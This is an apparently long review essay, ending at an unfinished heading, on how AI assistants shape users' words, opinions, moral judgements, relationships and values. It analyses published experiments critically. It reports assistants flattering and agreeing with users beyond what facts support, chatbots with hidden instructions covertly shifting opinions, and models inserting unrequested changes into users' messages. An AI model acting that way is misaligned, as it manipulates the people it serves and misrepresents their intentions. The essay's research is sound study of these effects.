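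People pick up words from each other about as much as they do from assistants, but millions of people talk to the same few assistants. The podcasters could have picked up words that ChatGPT often uses without using it themselves, through conversation or through articles and emails that other people wrote with it.

A word can spread this way without anyone expecting others to use it. Only 15 of the 496 participants noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary, as we would expect if they were picking up a habit. The experiment lasted less than an hour and used words that listeners wouldn't disapprove of, so it can't show how long such habits last or whether people keep them when a listener does disapprove.

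### Opinions in co-writing

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first experiment on whether an assistant that helps people write about a public issue changes what they think about it. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without an assistant. The others saw suggested text whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word. The suggestions came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. The researchers gave it hidden instructions to praise social media to about half of these participants and to criticise it to the rest.

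People whose assistant praised social media were about twice as likely to argue in its favour as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (*d* = 0.22). An assistant that criticised social media had a similar effect in the other direction (*d* = 0.19). Haste doesn't fully explain the result, since even people who spent four to six minutes writing about five sentences tended to favour the assistant's view in their posts.

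Jakesch and colleagues liken this influence to a default. A suggestion makes one opinion easier to express, much as a default makes one option easier to choose. But writers can't easily see which opinion an assistant favours. Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the suggestions found them unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two similar experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later ran with newer models and 2,582 people. In the first, on standardised testing in schools, people who wrote with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had less effect, so the information in the suggestions can't explain all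 of the shift. About 30% of participants with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too, which Scientific American also reports.

The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks beforehand and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's, while the control group's didn't change. Neither experiment tested whether the shift lasts.

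*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, suggests a possible mechanism. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they saw. A person who could have thought of good reasons on both sides may therefore spend most of the time considering one side. This would also explain why people who accepted none of the assistant's text still changed their opinions.

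### Whether warnings help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others just afterwards. Dolan reports that neither step reduced the shift in opinion.

Warnings have worked better in other studies. In the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified items with help from a biased AI model. Those who knew the model made errors were less likely to copy its bias. In the third experiment, the warning did not stop people following wrong suggestions while the model was helping them, but it reduced the bias in decisions they later made alone. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested chatbots that talked with people about political and economic misconceptions. Participants with reason to think the chatbot was politically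 biased found it less persuasive (*d* = −0.31).

These results are compatible if a warning helps only when people can tell what to discount. Users can tell a chatbot's argument from their own, and a classification can turn out to be wrong. But a suggested phrase becomes part of the user's own sentence, often one she agrees with, and she can't easily tell what she would have written without it. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. An experiment could do so by giving the same warning to people who read the arguments as a list and to people who see them as suggestions.

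### Moral judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could change how people judge right and wrong. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the acts again.

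The chatbot had hidden instructions to encourage leniency if a participant's first rating of an act was above 5, and strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. The chatbot encouraged only 26 of the 47 participants to be stricter about any of the acts.

| | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
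| Push towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report very large effects that grew over the two weeks. For the push towards strictness, they give a *d* of 1.58 straight after the conversation and 2.27 later. These figures don't fit the paper's own p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. With 26 people, a *d* of 1.58 would give a p-value below one in a million, but the paper gives 0.001. The p-values do fit if the numbers labelled *d* are really the standard deviations of people's changes. The effect size is then the average change divided by that number:

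straight after the conversation: 1.25 ÷ 1.58 = 0.79

two weeks later: 1.48 ÷ 2.27 = 0.65

For the push towards leniency, the same calculation gives 0.61 and 0.64 among the 47 participants. The effects are therefore substantial, but they did not clearly grow. (They compare people's average change with how much the changes vary, so they can't be set directly against a *d* between two groups.)

Choosing the direction from the first rating creates another problem. Suppose someone's ratings of an act average 6.5 but vary from day to day. If she happens to give it an 8, her next rating will probably be lower, whatever happens in between. This is called regression to the mean. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the same way they would tend to move without it. The acts in the control condition started near the middle on average, so rises and falls among them could cancel out,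 and their steady average doesn't show that regression was absent.

The researchers checked for regression to the mean by splitting the control acts into those whose ratings started above 5 and those whose ratings started below. Right after the conversations, ratings had clearly changed for the acts the chatbot discussed but not for either set of control acts, so regression does not appear to explain the immediate effect. Two weeks later, however, ratings of the control acts that started above 5 had also fallen, while ratings of the acts on which the chatbot had urged leniency had barely changed since the conversations. This narrowed the gap between them, so some of the lasting change towards leniency may be regression.

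The paper's overall measure of persuasion still shows a difference after two weeks, but it doesn't remove this doubt. For acts the chatbot discussed, the measure counts movement in the direction of the chatbot's push as positive, and that push is usually towards the middle. For control acts, it counts every rise as positive and every fall as negative. Regression to the mean would therefore raise the first score but largely cancel out in the second. A fairer test would compare discussed and control acts that started with the same rating, and follow both through to the last rating.

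The control conversations also didn't prompt participants to think about the act for five minutes, so some of the immediate change may have come from reflection. Talking with a friend or writing for a few minutes might have prompted the same reflection.

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that a chatbot is arguing with them and like it just as much. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds would have been a better test. Their views on how severely to punish the people in the scenarios changed less consistently than their moral judgements, so someone who came to think an act less wrong did not necessarily favour a lighter punishment.

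### Assistants without instructions to persuade

In the experiments on co-writing and moral judgements, researchers told the assistant which view to promote. The results show how a company, or a customer who writes the assistant's instructions, could influence users on purpose. An assistant on its default settings might influence users less, or move different users in different directions, so the results don't show what effect it has.

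In the social media experiment, Jakesch and colleagues first gave GPT-3 a single hidden instruction at the start of each post to favour one side. When a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model followed the participant's opinion instead, so the team had to add a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Without any instruction, the model would presumably have agreed with participants even more. Teng and colleagues' chatbot usually pushed against the participant's first judgement. An ordinary assistant that tends to agree could leave such judgements alone or strengthen them.

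Still, an assistant can influence people without being instructed to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, some participants talked to an assistant that had been given no side to argue, and their opinions moved in a consistent direction anyway. When the assistant was assigned a side, it was most persuasive if that side matched the way it already leaned. An experiment that instructs an assistant to argue for only one side may therefore measure the combined effect of the instruction and the assistant's default leaning. The assistant also flattered or agreed with nearly everyone, which changed how people experienced the conversation but not their opinions.

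*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) examined how people's values change when an assistant helps them think through a dilemma without taking a side. The paper notes that comparing a persuasive chatbot with an unrelated conversation can't show this effect. People's priorities shifted temporarily towards a more personal focus. The study is closer to ordinary use than Teng and colleagues' design, and it suggests that an assistant can affect what people consider important even when it isn't arguing for a position.

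In the largest study of ordinary presets, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults rated political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from one of these, without instructions to persuade anyone. Participants could edit the result until it reflected their opinion, but did so only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63% of the time.

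About 10,000 readers, who did not know AI was involved, then judged the writers from their paragraphs. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. Readers also rated the AI paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. All three assistants changed readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every scale. The changes were largest when the assistant had only a rating or a list of reasons to work from, but they also appeared when writers only asked it to improve a full paragraph.

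Most writers said they would not want AI to make their politics look more extreme. Warning them that it tends to do so had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it to their own. Telling the assistant to preserve the writer's position didn't clearly reduce the exaggeration. The exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 3.4 when the assistant produced several paragraphs and selected the one that a second model predicted would distort the writer's position least. But writers then preferred the AI text in 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because the selected paragraphs also made them seem less confident and less clear. A company that made this method its default might therefore lose users.

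AI help doesn't always make opinions look stronger. In a smaller study, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy use of a model raised the share of essays that took no side by 68.9%, compared with essays people wrote alone. The results may differ from Röttger and colleagues' because the tasks did. Their assistants were given a stated position, or reasons for one, to turn into a paragraph, whereas an assistant given only an essay question may present both sides by default. If participants in the smaller study chose how much to use the model, those who relied on it most may also have started with weaker opinions.

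Both studies measured the opinions a text conveys, which may differ from those its author holds after writing it. But the text can still influence its readers. When Röttger and colleagues showed paragraphs to nearly 8,000 new readers, the AI versions moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further towards the paragraph's position than the human versions did, on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference was 2.9 points for paragraphs where AI had changed the impression of the writer most, and undetectable where AI had changed that impression little. An assistant can therefore influence public opinion by making its users' writing more persuasive, even if it doesn't change the users' own opinions.

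### What readers infer about other people

The experiments by Yakura, Jakesch, Teng and their colleagues measured people's own words, opinions and moral judgements, not what participants thought others believed or approved of. Someone who now calls a manager's favouritism less immoral has changed a personal value, but may still expect colleagues to condemn it.

The study of political paragraphs comes closest to measuring beliefs about other people, because readers had to judge what each writer thought. They did not judge how common an opinion was. If a third of the posts in an online discussion had AI help, and readers formed their picture of the public by averaging what they read, the typical participant would seem only 1.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the two sides only 3 points further apart.

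Such a public would also seem calmer than it is, whereas readers of Twitter's ranked feed saw more anger than readers of a chronological one. AI writing help could therefore lead people to overestimate how much others disagree with them but underestimate how angry those others are. Researchers could test this by showing readers a whole discussion, written with or without AI help, and asking them how many people out of 100 hold each view.

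Polished writing could also change what readers expect. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers seemed clearer and better educated when they had AI help. Weak writers gained most, so readers saw less difference between people. Someone who mostly receives messages like this may start to see an ordinary, slightly clumsy email as careless, even if she has no view on whether people should use AI.

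## Agreement, reliance and what users expect of other people

People also ask assistants for advice about other people. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister might describe the quarrel to ChatGPT before deciding whether to apologise. If most people would think her in the wrong and the assistant tells her she did nothing wrong, the reply is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user beyond what the facts support. Such replies might make users feel less obliged to apologise, and users might start to expect friends to agree with them as readily as the assistant does.

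### Why assistants lean towards agreement

Developers train assistants to give replies that people rate highly, and people often like agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 500 Americans discussed a personal situation with three versions of an assistant. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one questioned their views. Asked which version they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, against 33% expected by chance, and almost half chose one of the other two. Those who chose the agreeing version tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen version gave the most useful advice.

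Developers usually combine several scores in training, and the balance between them can decide how often an assistant agrees. Suppose an accuracy score marks agreement with a mistaken user down by 0.3, while a score based on users' ratings marks it up by 0.5. If accuracy has 80% of the weight, agreeing loses 0.14 points overall (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5). If accuracy has 60%, agreeing gains 0.02 points. Take a model that would agree half the time before this training, and apply the earlier training formula with a *β* of 0.1. It then agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time under the first weighting and 55% under the second. (The numbers are invented.)

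### When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's manner

The flattering update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 seems to have gone wrong in this way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the few users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, and that the company's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

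Users liked the update in a trial, but the company had to withdraw it within days. One explanation is that people enjoy a compliment when they judge a single reply but tire of compliments in every reply. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, says the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. It also says that one default personality can't suit everyone when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

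In August 2025, users protested the opposite change. OpenAI made GPT-5 the model behind ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and announced later that month that it was making GPT-5 warmer.

The protest shows that some users had come to expect a manner that OpenAI had preset. It is weaker evidence of how many users felt this way, because only those who minded had a reason to complain, and OpenAI had changed the menu and the usage limits at the same time. When the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then, people had to pay for a subscription and pick the model from a menu, so this figure doesn't show how many would have kept GPT-4o as a default. The protesters' expectations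 were also about a product, so the protest doesn't show whether people come to expect the same manner from their friends.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared how 11 models and people responded to requests for personal advice. They counted only answers that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do. People approved in 39% of cases. The paper reports a rate 48% higher for the models and describes this as a difference from the 39% baseline, so it appears to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. However, a typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 requests, so the models rarely disapproved openly but also didn't approve of most of what users told them.

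The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose posts whose top comment said that the writer was in the wrong, and asked the models for a one-word verdict. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. This result shows that they often miss a fault that people see. It is weaker evidence that they favour the user, because random guessing would give about 50%, and every mistake on these posts counts as siding with the writer. A fuller test would also include posts whose writers the forum had cleared, and count how often the models blamed them.

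A third set contained statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models approved in 47% of the cases where they took a clear position.

The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all of which now have successors, so the percentages may not apply to the assistants in use in late 2026. Companies also measure sycophancy, but with different tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Those results may be a poor guide to how a model responds to quarrels between sisters. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Anthropic of real conversations with Claude, in which sycophancy was most common in relationship advice. A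 model's average score across all topics could therefore understate how often it takes the user's side in a personal conflict.

### Apologising and making amends

To measure the effect on users, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant that had hidden instructions to take one of these positions. All participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends, on scales from 1 to 7.

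| Experiment | Participants | Effect of the supportive reply on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a friendly or a machine-like style of reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply said to come from a person or from AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| The participant's own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

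Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a supportive one. Yet participants trusted the supportive assistant 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They trusted a reply less when they believed it came from AI, but it influenced their judgement about as much either way.

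These effects are large, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of praise alone, because the other assistant was told to treat the user's actions as unjustified. The difference therefore combines the effects of support and criticism. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people that did use a neutral assistant. After a single conversation, people whose assistant agreed with them did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than people with the neutral assistant. The experiment did not measure willingness to apologise in these outcomes, but the results suggest that criticism accounts for much of Cheng and colleagues' result. If so, an assistant that merely stops praising its users may not lead them to apologise more, and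 it might have to point out what they did wrong.

These results cover only what people intended or wrote in an experiment, and nobody checked whether they later made up with the other person. But small effects on individuals could matter more when both sides use an assistant. Suppose two friends share the blame for a quarrel, each consults an assistant, and each admits fault as often as people in the experiments did. If they decide independently, the chance that neither admits fault is 6% with critical assistants (0.25 × 0.25) and 25% with supportive ones (0.5 × 0.5). This is conjecture, since no experiment has given assistants to both sides of a quarrel.

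### Loneliness and time with other people

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters 12 times with an assistant that was agreeable, neutral or challenging, while a control group had no assistant. At the end, people with the agreeable assistant were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 and 5.70 on a 7-point scale, *d* = 0.20). They had not spent less time with others, and they felt about as well understood by other people. But they now felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by people, and were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to family and close friends.

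The agreeable assistant had benefits too. People felt better after talking to it and found the conversations more helpful. The researchers had chosen topics where the user's plans might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, so the difference between assistants may be smaller in everyday use.

In an earlier MIT and OpenAI study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested other features of an assistant. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5. The figures below are regression coefficients, and negative values mean less loneliness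 or dependence.

| Comparison | Who decided | Loneliness | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Chance | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Chance | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics instead of a free choice | Chance | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| More time per day with the chatbot | The participant | +0.03 | +0.10 |

The first three differences are small. They are also not purely the result of random assignment, because the calculation holds daily use constant even though voice increased it (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, against 4.4 with text). If extra time with a chatbot makes people lonelier, this method leaves out that part of the voice's effect.

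The last row shows a correlation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, even allowing for their initial loneliness, and they socialised less. Heavy use may have caused this, or people whose month went badly may have turned to the chatbot more. The same doubt applies to the finding that the advantages of voice faded among heavy users. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but everyone had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group and the season could explain both changes.

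In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw other people in person more often (by 0.18). Their mood and working hours didn't clearly change. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a final survey.

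This is better evidence than the correlation with heavy use, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew they had stopped and may have expected to feel more sociable. More of the one-day group dropped out (26%, against 14%), although an analysis that accounted for this gave similar results. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who rely on it most may not have taken part.

Among these studies, the longest on companion chatbots lasted about a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again. At the second survey, users who were more involved with the chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Because the researchers measured all three at once, they can't tell whether the chatbots displaced friends or users turned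 to them because they already lacked company. The paper also cites studies in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness.

### Relying on an assistant's judgement

Asking an assistant for information is different from letting it decide. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses "delegation" for cases where someone bases an important decision on an AI's recommendation with little checking, comparison or thought of their own. By this definition, the woman in the quarrel delegates if she decides not to apologise because ChatGPT told her she needn't, but not if she treats its reply as one opinion and also asks her brother.

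Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that the evidence for delegation is thin, since most studies record people's intentions or their own accounts of what they do. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. It also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons, so users don't accept whatever an assistant tells them.

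Delegation can also leave people better off, and any harm depends on what the assistant replaces. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may make a better decision with an assistant's help than alone, and someone with nobody to confide in isn't giving up a friend's advice by asking a chatbot.

### What people expect of friends

An assistant replies within seconds at any hour, so its users might come to think that friends should reply faster too. This is conjecture, because none of these experiments asked how soon a friend ought to answer. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women with an AI boyfriend, describes a participant who turned from her friends to the AI because it was "quicker and more convenient". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, quotes a user who wrote that the chatbot "has made it harder for real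 people to meet my expectations". These accounts show that some users compare people with AI, but not how common this is.

Assistants could instead make people more tolerant of slow replies from friends, which may matter less if an assistant can deal with the urgent part of a problem. The Japanese pupils who felt obliged to answer a friend's message tolerated silence in group chats, partly because somebody else could reply. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups of friends to use an assistant or not, then asking them how many hours a friend may take to reply before deserving criticism.

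The evidence about effort is better. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to discuss a personal situation with an agreeable or a neutral assistant, then imagine discussing it with someone they would normally confide in. Those with the agreeable assistant expected to need more effort to make that person understand (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the matter enough (*d* = 0.26). The researchers measured both effects directly, but the effects concern how people expect a conversation to go. Someone can expect a friend to be slow to understand without thinking the friend should do better.

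Akbulut and colleagues came closer to measuring norms. For five days, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice, and the researchers recorded their attitudes to norms for dealing with people and with AI, and their willingness to seek advice from either. Seeking advice from AI could change people's stated willingness to ask other people. But every group used a chatbot, so some of the changes over time might have come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

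Norms about asking for help could also change. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, about 8% of the comments from people who had stopped using AI described asking family, friends or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an assistant for, such as a recipe. This suggests that people normally take some requests to assistants instead of to each other. The effect on norms is a matter of conjecture. If nearly everyone asks an assistant first, a colleague who asks a person may seem lazy, or the question may seem friendlier because it was unnecessary.

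### Apologies and thanks that a machine helped to write

The effort of writing an apology is part of the evidence that the writer is sorry, and the same goes for a message of sympathy. In February 2023, a college at Vanderbilt University sent its students a message of sympathy after a shooting at another university. A line at the end disclosed that staff had used ChatGPT to write it. Students objected, and the college apologised. At least some students evidently already held an injunctive norm against machine-written condolences, three months after ChatGPT's release.

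An experiment by Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei, published in 2023, suggests that people mainly object to the missing effort. Participants wrote to an imaginary friend about something in their lives and received a supportive reply. Those who learned that the friend had used AI to improve the reply thought the friend had made less effort and were less satisfied with the friendship. Participants reacted similarly when they learned that another person had helped the friend. The friend was imaginary, though, and a real one would have other ways to show that they cared.

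Readers usually don't know who or what wrote a message. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised experiments on the short replies that messaging apps suggest. The suggestions made conversations faster and more positive in tone, and participants rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But they thought less of a partner whom they suspected of using the suggestions. Suggested replies can therefore improve a relationship as long as neither person suspects the other of using them. The finding about suspicion is less certain, because people may suspect partners whom they already find impersonal.

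These results suggest that as AI help spreads, a well-written apology becomes weaker evidence of effort, even when the writer did all the work, because the reader can't rule out an assistant. People who want to show they mean it may then prefer to phone or visit. But if everybody comes to assume some help with wording, readers may stop minding it, much as few people now object to spelling checkers. Repeating Liu and colleagues' experiment every year would show which is happening.

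### Curtness and machine-like manners

People can give an assistant orders without a greeting or a "please", and some worry that this will lead people to treat each other the same way. The evidence for this is slight. In a 2021 study, Alexis Hiniker and colleagues had 22 children talk to a software character that taught them to say "bungo" whenever it spoke too slowly. Most of the children later said "bungo" to a parent who spoke slowly, but few said it to a researcher. The children could carry a habit over from a machine to a person, but they seem to have considered who they were talking to.

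A broader theory is that people will become more like the machines they deal with. Nield (2026), in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*, describes a paper by Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues on customer service robots and chatbots. The researchers suggest that customers gradually drop their quirks and adopt phrasing that a machine handles easily, which they call "robotoid humanness". The paper is entirely theoretical. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, similarly argue that constant use of chatbots draws people away from mutual engagement and towards one-sided conversation.

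In the experiment on synonyms, people kept using a chatbot's word after the conversation ended, so some carry-over is plausible. But assistants are usually polite and wordy, so users who copied that manner would become more courteous. Users would become curter only if they carried over the way they give an assistant orders. A company that introduces an assistant in some offices before others could find out which happens by comparing greetings, thanks and message length in the emails that colleagues write to each other without its help.

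## Models of what assistants do to a whole population's values

Most experiments with AI assistants last between an hour and a few weeks, but values usually change over years. Researchers therefore use mathematical models to work out how small influences could add up. They can use these models to identify which quantities would matter most to measure, but not to show that assistants have changed anyone's values.

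### Memory as a pull towards the past

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values. All three work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

Take a lawyer who has told her assistant for years that her career comes first. Her father falls ill, and as he needs more care, it would suit her to give more weight to family. But the assistant's memory still describes her as ambitious, and its advice reflects that. The model tracks three positions on a scale of how much weight to give family:

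- V is the weight she gives it now.
- E is the weight that would suit her circumstances best.
- M is the weight she gives it according to the assistant's picture of her.

At each step in time, V and M change as follows:

change in V = *s* × (N − V) + *w* × (E − V) + *a* × (M − V) + a small random change

change in M = *r* × (V − M)

N is the average position of the people she knows, and *s* is how strongly she follows them. The other rates are how fast she learns from her circumstances (*w*), how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her (*a*), and how fast it updates that picture (*r*). A rate of 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap at each step.

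Despite the paper's title, the model represents values rather than social norms. It has no separate variable for what people believe others do or approve of. It also has no tipping points like those in the threshold model, because values change gradually in it.

### How far a user falls behind

Leave out neighbours and random changes, and suppose that E moves steadily at speed *v*. Eventually V and M move at the same speed, but both trail behind. For M to move at speed *v*, it must trail V by *v* ÷ *r*. The assistant then holds the user back by *a* × *v* ÷ *r* at each step, so her own learning, *w* × (E − V), has to make up for that as well as cover *v*. This gives:

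E − V = (*v* ÷ *w*) × (1 + *a* ÷ *r*)

Tomašev and colleagues derive the same formula. If *v* is 0.01 and *w* is 0.1, a user whose assistant has no pull trails her circumstances by 0.1. If the assistant has a pull of 0.2 and updates at a rate of 0.1, she trails by 0.3. If it has the same pull but updates at only 0.02, she trails by 1.1. Slow updating can therefore do as much harm as a strong pull. Her friends don't help her catch up if everyone faces the same change, because they are trailing too.

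The same equations give much smaller effects if E takes steps of the same size up or down at random, rather than changing steadily in one direction, because an outdated memory does less harm when circumstances sometimes return to what they were. The pull then makes the typical gap about 1.6 times as large with the faster assistant and 2.7 times with the slower one, compared with 3 and 11 times under steady change.

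The gap widens if the user also learns about the world through the assistant. In an extension of the model, part of what she takes to be her circumstances is the assistant's picture of her. If that part is half, the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.7.

### What the simulations add

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people, each with an assistant and a position on 60 value scales. Everyone faced the same circumstances on 40 of the scales, while circumstances differed between groups on the other 20. As the assistants' influence grew stronger, people's values fitted their circumstances less well.

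The researchers then changed the circumstances suddenly and timed how long people took to recover most of the fit they had lost. Recovery was slowest when the pull was above 0.25 and the updating rate was below 0.1. After an extreme change, a population with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while the values of one with a pull of 0.5 stayed far from what suited the new circumstances, and its members kept using their assistants heavily. The paper calls this a trust trap. In the model, people use an assistant as long as its picture of their values matches the values they hold, even if both are out of date.

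Lock-in, where values stay fixed after the conditions that suited them have changed, is a long delay in this model rather than a permanent state, so "trap" is too strong a word. Once circumstances stop changing, the assistant's picture of the user catches up and the pull disappears. With the paper's usual rates, the equations imply that the remaining gap eventually halves every 14 steps with no pull, every 32 steps with a pull of 0.1, and every 89 steps with a pull of 0.5. The second population was still recovering when the simulation ended, 120 steps after the change.

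The delay could spread to institutions. If laws and workplaces also adjust towards people's average values, they change more slowly when people do. With an adjustment rate of 0.05 and the worked case's other rates, circumstances change at 67% of their original speed if assistants have no pull, and at 40% if the pull is 0.2 and the updating rate is 0.1.

### Assistants that hold users to what they said before

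Some evidence suggests that assistants give too much weight to a user's past. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six AI models and a simulated executive discuss whether it had been right to remove an employee. After ten rounds, the executive asked for an email or announcement that went against the position they had reached. The models wrote it in 197 of 270 runs. When five of the models received the same requests with no earlier conversation, they wrote every message.

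GPT-5.5 wrote the text in all 45 of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only four. In most of its other runs, Claude first asked the executive to explain or reconsider. (OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.) Of the 197 texts, 36% contained changes nobody had asked for, such as an added apology.

Yang then tested how people respond to such changes. In an imaginary investment task, participants wrote a letter supporting a start-up with an assistant's help, then changed their minds and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the scripted assistant instead wrote a letter suspending the plan. Forty-five sent it, including 11 who still said their final intention was to cancel.

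These experiments show that an assistant can hold back a person's behavior, at least within one session, but not that it holds back what the person values, which is what *a* stands for.

### The case for adaptive assistants

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should reduce its influence on a user whose values no longer fit their circumstances, and restore it once the user has adapted. In their simulation, this let users adapt after a sudden change. But if the assistant kept updating its model of the user slowly, the outdated model drew users partway back toward their old values when the assistant's influence returned. Updating faster during the change largely prevented this.

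To remedy lock-in, the assistant would have to know what the lawyer's circumstances call for, but it can't observe how much weight she ought to give her father. If a company supplied one answer for everybody, the remedy would itself be a shared preset. The model also treats every change in circumstances as one people should follow. The researchers acknowledge that this is wrong for harmful changes, such as an erosion of human rights, where attachment to earlier values may protect people.

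Some users also want an assistant to hold them to an earlier decision. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant not to write complete code because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code anyway, the assistant declined, and he was delighted. A simpler rule would be for the assistant to follow the latest instruction unless the user has asked it not to.

### One's own past or a company's preset

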